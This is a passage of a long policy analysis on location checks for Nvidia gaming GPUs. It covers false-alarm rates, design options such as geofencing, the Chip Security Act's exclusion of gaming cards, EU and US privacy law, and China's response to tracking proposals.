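Cards already in use would weaken any scheme for years. If owners replace their cards every five years on average, a feature in all new cards would reach only about a fifth of the cards in use in the first year. Smugglers could buy older RTX 4090s and 5090s secondhand. An update might bring some of these cards into the scheme if they have suitable keys, but owners could choose not to install it.

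Data center staff would be the hardest part of the system to replace in a home. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) see timed checks as a first line of detection, followed by video or on-site inspections if something looks wrong. They also suggest asking operators to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A data center can assign an employee to show an inspector around or mail a GPU. A gamer would have to let a stranger inspect their home, by video or in person, or mail in their only graphics card.

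### What happens with ten million cards?

As a hypothetical example, if a company checked 10 million gaming cards once a month and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would flag 10,000 innocent owners a month. The same error rate among the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence would produce 100 false alarms, each at a business that could investigate.

Suppose also that smugglers have taken 1,000 of the 10 million cards to China and that the system flags every one. The first month would bring about 11,000 alarms, of which only 9 percent would be genuine, so investigators would have to check roughly ten innocent owners for each smuggled card.

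The checks would be cheap to run. Ten million checks a month is about four per second. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide system for data centers would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Spread across 10 million cards, that is at most $1.25 per card per year. A network for homes might need servers in more cities, but the price would hardly deter Nvidia. Answering 10,000 complaints a month by email, at ten minutes each, would take only about ten full-time employees. But an email exchange would rarely prove where a card was, so resolving complaints would take further, more expensive work.

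Repeating a failed check would help only with random errors. If all the errors were random, a second check would cut monthly false alarms from 10,000 to about 10, because two independent failures would occur in only one case in a million. An owner with a satellite connection or a VPN would fail both times, so the remaining false alarms would keep affecting the same people, many of them in rural areas or unusually careful about privacy.

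Nvidia could flag fewer people by checking only its most powerful models, the ones that need a license for export to China. If those were one card in twenty, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 500. Most gamers would avoid the checks, but the owners still subject to them would be those who had spent the most on their cards.

### Four possible designs

The burden on an owner depends on what the card reports and what happens when a check fails.

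| Design | What it collects | What failure costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant key | Nothing from the PC, though the manufacturer may keep a list of keys | Nothing, because no one runs a check |
| Attestation on request | A signed report on the card's identity or firmware, and the time of the request | Access to the service that asked |
| Periodic location reports | The card's identity, its internet address, its reply times and a history of results | Questions from the company, and possibly an investigation |
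| Geofencing | Usually the same as location reports | A slow or unusable card |

A dormant key is a device key that no program uses yet. It would do nothing against smuggling by itself, but it would let Nvidia turn on one of the other designs later without waiting for people to buy new cards. Nvidia would have to decide at the factory whether to record each public key. Without that record, Nvidia might still be able to recognize a genuine card by a certificate stored on the chip, but it couldn't link the card to a particular sale. Owners couldn't practically notice a dormant key, so their reaction would depend on whether Nvidia disclosed it or someone else discovered it.

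Attestation on request could benefit owners directly. Before paying for a used RTX 4090, a buyer could use it to verify the card's model and check its identity against a list of stolen cards. A game publisher could use attestation reports against cheats, as Activision already does with the TPM. This design would help an export agency very little, because a smuggler would never request a report.

Periodic location reports are the closest equivalent to Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia would often learn little from the location itself, since a home's internet address already suggests the city. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* observed that any hardware that contacts a server could be open to similar tracking. But the reports would also link a growing history to a permanent identity. Daily reports kept for a year would show when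 the PC was in use and when it moved to another region. A monthly report kept only until the next one arrived would reveal much less. In some countries, Nvidia might need the owner's consent to collect either.

Geofencing would act automatically on the result of a location check. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mentions that regulators might one day lock or slow chips in restricted places. The Chip Security Act would not require this. AI Frontiers draws a comparison with iPhones, which owners can disable remotely after a theft, but a geofence could disable a card against its owner's wishes.

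In the example of 10 million cards, a geofence that acted on every alarm would wrongly slow or disable 10,000 cards a month, worth about $20 million at the RTX 5090's launch price. A 30-day grace period would give owners time to fix a connection, but it would also let a smuggled card work for up to 30 days after its last successful check. A card in a cabin without internet would still stop working when the period ended.

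Geofenced cards would also depend on the location service for as long as people used them. A server outage longer than the grace period could disable cards everywhere at once. Before shutting the service down, Nvidia would have to remove the restriction from every card, including those that had not been online for years.

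## Why did the Chip Security Act come to exclude gaming GPUs?

The Chip Security Act would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with definitions broad enough to cover Nvidia's two most powerful gaming cards. A draft written two months later dropped the checks on gaming cards, and later versions kept that exclusion. No public evidence shows that gamers brought this about. The exclusion came with several changes that suited chipmakers, and it matched the sponsors' stated aim of stopping AI chip smuggling.

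### What the first bill covered

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described it as a measure for makers of AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* covered every chip in the Commerce Department's export-control categories 3A090 and 3A001.z, and every computer or other product in categories 4A090 and 4A003.z, without defining an AI chip.

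Whether a gaming GPU fell under the bill therefore depended on the export rules. Since late 2023 those rules have given each chip a score called total processing performance:

TPP = T × b

A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more belongs in category 3A090, whatever its purpose. At Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 scores about 661 × 8, or 5,290, and the RTX 5090 about 838 × 8, or 6,700. The H100 scores about 15,800. Category 4A090 covers assemblies and computers that contain such a chip, so it includes finished RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards and gaming PCs built around them.

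Whether a chip scoring below 4,800 is controlled depends partly on its purpose. A data center chip can fall under 3A090 with a score as low as 1,600 if it has enough performance for its silicon area. Chips in this range that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt. The RTX 5080, which scores about 3,600, has enough performance for its area that it would need a license as a data center product, but it is exempt as a gaming card. Nvidia also made weaker versions of its top cards for China, the RTX 4090 D and 5090 D, which score about 4,700 and 4,750.

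The May 2025 bill thus covered the RTX 4090 and 5090 but not the weaker GeForce cards. Commerce would have had 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on both cards before anyone exported them, shipped them between foreign countries or transferred them within one. Export law counts a change of user inside a foreign country as a transfer. Taken literally, the rule would have applied to a gamer in Berlin who sold a used RTX 4090 to a neighbor.

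The bill did not regulate cards sold and used in the United States. But Nvidia sells the same models in many countries, and it would probably have put the feature in every card rather than make a separate version for Americans.

The bill could also have led beyond location checks to restrictions on how chips work. Commerce would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and would then have had to require any it judged appropriate. Those could have included a mechanism that slowed or disabled a smuggled RTX 5090.

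### What PC enthusiasts read about it

Gamers who followed the hardware press could easily have missed that the bill affected them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who became one of its sponsors, had told Reuters earlier that month that he wanted rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* compared Foster's plan to a spy movie, but said it concerned Nvidia's AI chips, not PC gaming. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* also presented it as a plan for AI chips. The plan had no published text to check yet, and readers of these articles had no reason to think it might involve a card in their own PC.

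### How the text changed

| Version | Gaming GPUs that score 4,800 or more | Deadline for the first requirement | Kill switches and geofencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Covered when exported | 180 days | Commerce must study ways to alter smuggled chips |
| July 2025 draft | No checks required, and Commerce may remove them from the definition | One year | Not required |
| August 2025 amendment | As in July | One year | Not required |
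| March 2026 committee text | No checks required on chips exported for uses other than AI | One year | Not required |
| June 2026 amendment | Outside the definition | One year | Not required |

The exclusion first appeared in two clauses of a July 15 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). One let the Commerce Secretary narrow the Act's definition of covered products to those "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". The other, a rule of construction, barred officials and courts from reading the Act as directing the Secretary to require checks on products marketed for other purposes. The RTX 5090 stayed within the definition unless the Secretary removed it, but the Act no longer directed Commerce to require checks on it.

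The same draft eased the bill in other ways. It doubled the first deadline to one year and let companies use on-site audits or certifications instead of electronic checks. It did not require kill switches, geofencing or hardware-based location checks. It also exempted companies that only manufacture chips designed by others, and let Commerce waive the requirements in some cases where foreign competitors were undermining the Act's goals.

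On August 29, 2025, Huizenga's office had a discussion draft ready for the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) kept the data center limit and the clause on kill switches but dropped the study of ways to alter smuggled chips. The text includes a bracketed question about what records Commerce would have to keep, so the drafters were still working on it.

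The Act did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the indictment had given the bill new urgency. Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*, reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government described a voice vote.

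According to the *Action Alert* (2026) from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the committee text did not cover chips exported "for non-AI use cases". That summary is looser than the drafts before and after it. A test based on use would cover an RTX 5090 sold to an AI company, while a test based on marketing would not.

Huizenga offered the Act again on June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the next defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) moved the exclusion into the definition, so it no longer depended on a decision by the Secretary. The amendment also required the Secretary, who previously had the option to narrow the definition, to keep it limited to data center products.

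The June amendment also added the word "designed". A product is now excluded only if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers, so a chipmaker could not avoid the Act just by changing its advertising. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because the exclusion is in the definition of "covered integrated circuit" while the requirements apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". Other clauses make the intention clear.

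Under another new clause, the Act does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. The Act would therefore not reach an American gamer's RTX 5090 even if the data center limit were removed. Nvidia could still build one feature into every card for the sake of its exports.

The amendment also narrowed the clause on hardware. The 2025 drafts did not require a "hardware-based" location check, and that phrase might have kept Commerce from requiring any check that relied on a key stored in the chip. The 2026 wording excludes only checks that need physical changes to hardware, so Commerce could require a software check that uses a key already in the chip. Many data center GPUs have such a key.

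### What "designed or marketed for" leaves out

The exclusion depends on what a company made and sold a product for, not on how the buyer uses it. Suppose a reseller exports 100 RTX 5090s to Malaysia, where the buyer installs them in servers to run AI models. Nvidia designed those cards for PCs and advertises them to gamers, so the Act would not require location checks on them, even after they went into the servers. Other export rules might still forbid the sale.

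Nvidia has its own reason to keep gaming GPUs distinct from data center GPUs, which sell for far more. In late 2017 it changed the license for its GeForce drivers to forbid most use in data centers. A smuggler can ignore that license, but it is good evidence that Nvidia does not market the cards for servers.

The exclusion would probably not apply to a complete server containing eight RTX 5090s, because the server is itself a computer in category 4A090 and its maker designed it for a data center. The exclusion would apply to the same eight cards in retail boxes, so an exporter could avoid the requirement by shipping the cards separately and having someone assemble the server abroad.

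The exclusion may not cover the RTX 5090, because Nvidia also uses that card's chip design, GB202, in a server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. Commerce could apply the test to the bare chip and argue that Nvidia designed GB202 partly for data centers. The RTX 5090 would be exempt if Commerce applied the test to the finished product instead. That reading is more likely, because the other would bring one of the few gaming cards that need the exclusion back under the Act.

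Gaming GPUs excluded from the Act are still subject to other export controls. Exporting an RTX 5090 to China requires a license, and the June amendment preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that applicants for export licenses have no presumption of approval. Commerce could perhaps make a location check a condition of a particular license, but that would affect certain shipments, not every card sold in shops.

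### Who wanted the exclusion?

Neither Huizenga's announcement of the committee vote nor the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions gaming. No known letter, hearing or sponsor's statement shows that gamers' objections caused the change. The bill's drafters may have expected gamers to be angry and made the change before anyone complained, but they haven't said so in anything they have published.

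Other evidence also suggests that the chip industry had influence. Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and "industry feedback". A coalition of trade associations, including CCIA, commended the committee's outreach to industry in a letter urging it not to advance the bill yet. One of the signers was the Consumer Technology Association, whose members make and sell products for the home.

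The July 2025 draft also fits this explanation, because it introduced the exclusion together with longer deadlines, more ways to comply and a waiver, all of which would make the Act less burdensome for chipmakers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumed that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines, which is reasonable, but offered no evidence. No published document shows that a company asked for gaming GPUs to be excluded.

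The exclusion did not win over the industry's main trade group, if it was meant to. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill in March 2026, eight months after the exclusion first appeared.

A simpler explanation is that the sponsors never meant to include gaming GPUs. From the start, they and their supporters described the problem as smuggled AI chips. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page from the CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so most of the chips in the estimate must be data center GPUs. The May 2025 bill also covered two gaming cards because it borrowed categories from the export rules that happen to include them.

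The wording supports this account. Since 2023, the export rules had separated gaming chips from data center chips by how companies design and market them, so the drafters had a tested phrase available. They extended it to cards that score 4,800 or more, which the export rules still control.

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, also excluded gaming GPUs. SIA (2025) wrote to the leaders of both houses that September to express "serious concerns" about the bill. Because the bill did not involve tracking chips, fear of a privacy protest is unlikely to explain the exclusion. Lawmakers seem to have settled on data center use as a convenient way to define an AI chip.

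Some evidence points the other way. In a letter his office published in March 2026, Sen. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who leads the bill in the Senate, said the bill would require location verification for "export-controlled advanced chips", which, read literally, includes the RTX 4090. Huizenga also kept the exclusion after prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 with smuggling RTX 4090s, so by then the choice was probably deliberate. The sponsors may have decided that the trade in gaming GPUs was too small to justify the trouble.

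The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at the Commerce Department, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people might manage a system that deals with chipmakers, exporters and data centers, but without the exclusion for gaming GPUs they would also have to investigate thousands of false alarms from gamers' homes, which they could not do.

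The sponsors were most likely aiming at data centers, and talks with industry and the administration probably helped them correct an overly broad definition. Consumer protest is the least supported of the possible causes. The exclusion is poor evidence that gamers can stop a tracking feature, because the bill dropped gaming GPUs before most gamers could have known about the requirement.

### Kill switches and the Clipper chip

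The public argument about the Act has been more about control of the chip than gamers' privacy. Reber's post on Nvidia's blog, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, said that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and warned that either would create a single point of failure. The post listed products that depend on Nvidia GPUs, from CT scanners to air traffic radar and, last, game consoles, but did not single out gamers as the people at risk.

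Reber compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted from 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the phone also sent data identifying the chip, so investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of its key and decrypt the conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could forge the identifying block. The receiving phone checked the block with a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try values until one worked. With a forged block, the conversation would stay encrypted, but investigators would be unable to find the right key. The phones sold poorly outside government, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan.

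Supporters of the Act reject the comparison with the Clipper chip. The CAIS Action Fund points out that Clipper needed new hardware, used a secret algorithm, and gave the government access to private communications. A timed location check could run in software, and it would show roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is computing. The supporters are right about access to data, which is the most important difference. The comparison is stronger in that both features serve a government's purpose and offer little to the person using the device.

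The group overstates the Act when it says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The Act only provides that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require them. It does not remove any power Commerce may already have to require them under another law.

Its reassurance about surveillance is also too strong. It says companies would control the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. But the June 2026 amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, and make companies supply the information. The committee's March text, as Rehman quotes it, had made the reporting rule compulsory.

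The May 2025 bill would have given the Commerce Department similar power to record the location and user of every exported RTX 5090, including cards in private homes. Critics who called the bill a tracking law would have had a much stronger case if that version had survived.

The two sides also disagree about what Nvidia has conceded. Reber wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and the CAIS Action Fund quotes this in support of software location checks. His statement supports the view that such a check need not be a backdoor, but it is not an endorsement of the Act, because a legally required check is not optional.

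### Could chipmakers do it?

On March 3, 2026, SIA (2026) said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This objection would have been stronger against the original bill. By July 2025, the drafts already accepted audits and certifications, which require nothing on the chip.

Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the original report to November 12 and says Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

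Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it can work, but other evidence makes his account believable. Researchers had already demonstrated timed checks on the H100, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia said it would require many foreign cloud companies to use its location service. It is now hard to argue that the technology is infeasible for data center GPUs, even if it has limits in homes.

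The industry was also divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six companies had written to congressional leaders in favor of the Act. They argued that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and more sales. Those benefits matter to companies that sell or buy large numbers of data center chips, but not to a gamer, who needs no export approval to buy one card in a shop.

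### Where the measure stands

The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 3, 2026. The House passed its 2027 defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) had compared that bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November, Newsroom America described the Act as one of three chip security bills that might go into the Senate's version. Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

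The Act's chances then improved. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time backed a group of bills on chip sales to China. Politico called the endorsement significant. The report does not name the bills, and his support does not guarantee that any of them will reach the final defense bill.

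The Act's wording matters as much to gamers as whether it passes. If negotiators use the June 2026 definition, gaming GPUs will remain excluded. If they use only the export categories, as in the May 2025 bill, the Act would again require location checks for exported RTX 4090s and 5090s.

Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a license check before the chip could connect. That would come closer to geofencing than anything in the current Act. Its effect on gamers would depend on how Foster defines "advanced".

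## How could privacy law, foreign governments and rival chipmakers affect such a feature?

Even if Congress required location checks on gaming GPUs, the feature could meet resistance from more than just gamers. European privacy law would probably still require the owner's consent, whatever the American statute said. China has already discouraged purchases of an Nvidia chip after alleging that it could be tracked and shut down remotely. Competition would put less pressure on Nvidia than privacy law or foreign governments, because the company supplies about 89 percent of desktop graphics cards and its most powerful gaming card has no close rival.

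### When must a company ask before reading a card?

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, lets a company store information on a person's device, or read information already there, only if the person consents or one of two exceptions applies. The first covers access whose sole purpose is to carry a communication over a network. The second covers access strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

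The EU's national privacy regulators issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In its guidelines on Article 5(3), the EDPB (2024) treats a person's device as part of their private sphere. Article 5(3) therefore protects the device itself, whether or not the information on it is personal.

A location check on a gaming GPU closely fits the EU "cookie" rule. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU “Cookie” Notice*, a law firm's summary, notes that several pieces of hardware can together form one device, so a graphics card inside a PC should count. According to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023), the rule applies even if the party reading the information did not store it, so it would cover an identifier installed at the factory. It also covers information that a device generates and immediately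 sends to a server, such as a card's signed response to a challenge.

Whether the owner must consent then depends on the purpose of the check. Someone who asks a website to verify a used RTX 4090 has requested that service, so the site could read the card's identity without a separate consent box. A game publisher could argue that checking for cheats is necessary for the fair match a player asked to join. No gamer requests an export check, so neither exception would cover it.

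A company could avoid Article 5(3) by collecting less. An attestation result that never leaves the PC is outside the rule, and an internet address assigned by the user's internet provider may be too. Nvidia could estimate a PC's country from the address that requests a driver update, without reading anything from the card. But this method wouldn't prove which card was in the PC, and a VPN would defeat it.

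The guidelines don't bind courts, and Mondaq criticizes parts of them as a "landgrab". It mainly objects to how they treat tracking links in emails and information that a device holds only briefly. Reading a permanent number from someone's hardware is a much more ordinary case. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, named unique identifiers among the techniques that companies should not use to get around consent.

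### Can an American law replace consent?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets a company process personal data without consent when a legal obligation requires it. But the obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so the Chip Security Act would not qualify. Nvidia could instead claim a legitimate interest in obeying American law. That might satisfy the GDPR, but Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no exception for legitimate interests.

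Useful consent would be hard to obtain. European law requires people to give consent freely, and making the owner of a $1,999 card accept checks or lose the use of it would probably fail that test. If owners could refuse without penalty, their consent would be valid, but smugglers would refuse.

The penalties under European privacy law are large enough for Nvidia to take seriously. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. National regulators enforce the ePrivacy rules separately, and in September 2025 France's regulator fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million over cookies.

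European governments could remove the conflict. The ePrivacy Directive lets member states make exceptions for national security and criminal investigations, so a country that wanted to help the United States could pass a law authorizing the checks. A similar conflict arose after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States required airlines to hand over passenger records, which exposed them to penalties under European privacy law. The EU and the United States negotiated an agreement in 2004, and replaced it after the EU's highest court annulled it in 2006. Flights continued throughout. The EU had a strong reason to settle because its airlines needed to land in America, but it would have less to gain from an agreement on gaming cards.

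Without an agreement, Nvidia could turn the check off in Europe, much as Microsoft dropped its conditions for Windows 10 updates there. That would spare European gamers the check but give smugglers an obvious place to buy cards.

### Is a GPU's number personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for example by an identification number, location data or an online identifier. A number that identifies only a chip is a less obvious case, but two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help clarify it.

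In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing internet address could be personal data for a website operator that could legally get the internet provider's help to identify the visitor. In a 2023 case involving the truck maker Scania, it held that a vehicle identification number, which doesn't name anyone, becomes personal data for a company that can reasonably link it to the owner.

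By that reasoning, the identifier of an RTX 5090 sealed in a warehouse is not personal data. Once the card started reporting from someone's home, Nvidia would repeatedly receive the same number along with an internet address, and might also have the owner's name from a warranty claim or account. The number would then almost certainly be personal data in Nvidia's hands. The anonymous signatures that Camenisch helped design would make replies harder to link to a particular card, but each reply would still come from an internet address.

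In a 2025 case involving the EU's bank resolution agency, the court held that data stripped of names is not automatically personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone from it. A contractor that receives only "outside China" and a random case number might therefore hold no personal data, even though Nvidia does.

If the reports are personal data, Nvidia must collect no more than it needs, delete records it no longer needs, and let owners see what it holds. Fleet Intelligence's standard 365-day retention period would be hard to justify for a gamer if the only purpose is to check whether the card is in China today. A demand from the Commerce Department would not by itself entitle Nvidia to send it a European owner's records.

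EU privacy rules may change soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected that change in October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the package would also amend the ePrivacy rules on online tracking, so the consent requirement is less settled than the definition of personal data.

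### Does a radius of hundreds of kilometers count as precise?

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers. Several state and federal rules give extra protection to precise location, but they define it narrowly.

| Rule | What counts as precise |
|---|---|
| California's consumer privacy law | Within 1,850 feet (564 meters) |
| Virginia's and Texas's consumer privacy laws | Within 1,750 feet (533 meters) |
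| Federal rule on bulk data transfers to China and other countries of concern | Within 1,000 meters |
| Federal rule on children's online privacy | Enough to identify a street and town |
| GDPR | No threshold, since any location linked to a person is personal data |

A timed check would be too imprecise to fall within these limits. To guarantee that a card was within California's threshold of 564 meters, a server would need its reply in less than 0.006 ms, including the time the card took to sign. Even the best-case estimate for data centers, about 20 miles, is 57 times that distance. The stricter American rules would therefore not apply to the timing result, although they would apply to location data from a satellite receiver accurate to a few meters.

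Coarse reports would still have some protection. California counts device identifiers and internet addresses as personal information, so Nvidia would have to disclose what it collected and answer owners' requests to see it. The federal rule for children also covers persistent identifiers, but only if a service is directed at children under 13 or its operator knows a user is that young. California lets companies do what federal law requires, and a federal mandate would override conflicting state laws anyway, so American privacy law would affect a voluntary feature more than a compulsory one.

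The Federal Trade Commission could act against Nvidia if it broke its public promises. In the August 2025 post that rejected kill switches, Reber wrote that Nvidia supports monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent." If Nvidia later enabled reports in a driver without telling owners, the agency could call that statement deceptive. A clear notice before the update would remove most of the risk.

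The Constitution might also limit what the government could do with the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past locations. Those records placed the phone within areas of up to four square miles. Knowing only that a graphics card is in the western United States reveals far less, and people don't carry their graphics cards around all day as they do their phones. The government would have a good argument that *Carpenter* doesn't apply, at least while the reported locations remain that imprecise.

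### What did China allege about the H20?

The H20 is a data center GPU that Nvidia weakened to meet American export limits and sell in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. The agency gave two reasons in its notice, which Geopolitechs translates in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature.

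Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. The regulator's notice included no technical evidence, such as a test or a description of the alleged function. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to submit proof.

The location-tracking part of the allegation was technically plausible, because researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. But those checks need software on the server, and they don't show that Nvidia could secretly locate an H20. They also don't show that Nvidia could turn one off remotely, which remains an allegation.

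Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* claimed that the Chip Security Act included a remote kill switch, although even the original bill did not directly require one. It also cited a Reuters report on trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro as evidence that the bill's technology was already in use. Reuters had described devices that American authorities hid in selected shipments to catch smugglers, not a function built into every chip.

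Nvidia faced only a small fine, which Geopolitechs put at a maximum of 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The larger danger was a formal security review like the one that the American memory maker Micron failed in May 2023. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

Officials also discouraged purchases directly. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that authorities had sent companies notices advising against the H20, especially for government work. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

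### Did China ban a gaming card?

The evidence on gaming cards is mixed. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese customs had added the RTX 5090D V2 to a list of banned goods. Nvidia designed that card for Chinese gamers and 3D artists, with less memory than the ordinary RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* says the newspaper cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a trade database, lists the restriction as in force, but it relies on press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation.

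*Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Colorful, a Chinese company that makes the card, denied there was a ban and said it was still making and selling the card. Colorful has an obvious interest in reassuring customers and might have been using chips that were already in China, but it was also well placed to know whether it could still get them.

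Beijing wanted Chinese AI companies to use domestic chips, but they had been buying the card as a substitute for restricted data center GPUs. If the ban was real, that was probably the reason for it, rather than tracking. Asia Times described the reported ban as a setback for Chinese gamers and hobbyists.

The H20 episode shows that a foreign government can act on a tracking proposal before it becomes law. A location feature in GeForce cards would give Beijing a documented basis for concerns it has so far supported with allegations. In 1999, China ordered computer makers to disable the Pentium III's readable serial number. Nvidia could leave the feature out of its Chinese models, but if they used the same chip design as cards sold elsewhere, regulators might also object to a dormant key.

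Chinese companies have kept buying Nvidia's products despite official suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relayed a report of continued large purchases in October 2026. Companies that need computing power will apparently accept some political risk when the alternatives are worse or scarce.

### Could competitors sell "tracking-free" cards?

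The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2025), a trade group with 80 member companies, warned congressional leaders in a September 2025 letter that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free." It said American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. The letter cited no survey or lost order as evidence for this forecast.

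The group repeated the warning before the House committee considered the bill in 2026. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the group's representative Mike Flynn called foreign worries about American technology "unfounded" but argued that a government mandate would add to them. Flynn also objected that the latest draft mentioned "workload verification", or checks on what customers compute with their chips. This objection is stronger than the one about location, because a company may not mind revealing which country its data center is in but will want to keep its work secret.

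Both statements concern AI hardware bought by companies and governments. Gamers have fewer suppliers. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) reports that 11.2 million desktop graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* puts Nvidia's share of that market at about 89 percent, AMD's at 9 percent and Intel's at 2 percent.

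At those shares, Nvidia accounted for about 10 million cards and AMD for 1 million. If one in ten Nvidia buyers switched to AMD, AMD would have to double its output. That would be difficult while memory is scarce and expensive. AMD might have to raise prices, which would bring some of those buyers back to Nvidia.

Nvidia's share of the PC graphics card market moves a lot for reasons unrelated to consumer protest. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026) reports that it rose from 84 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent a year later, while AMD's fell from 15 to 5 percent. TechPowerUp links AMD's recent recovery partly to a shortage of Nvidia cards. If a protest lowered Nvidia's share by one percentage point, or about 112,000 cards in a quarter, the drop would be easy to mistake for the result of a supply problem.

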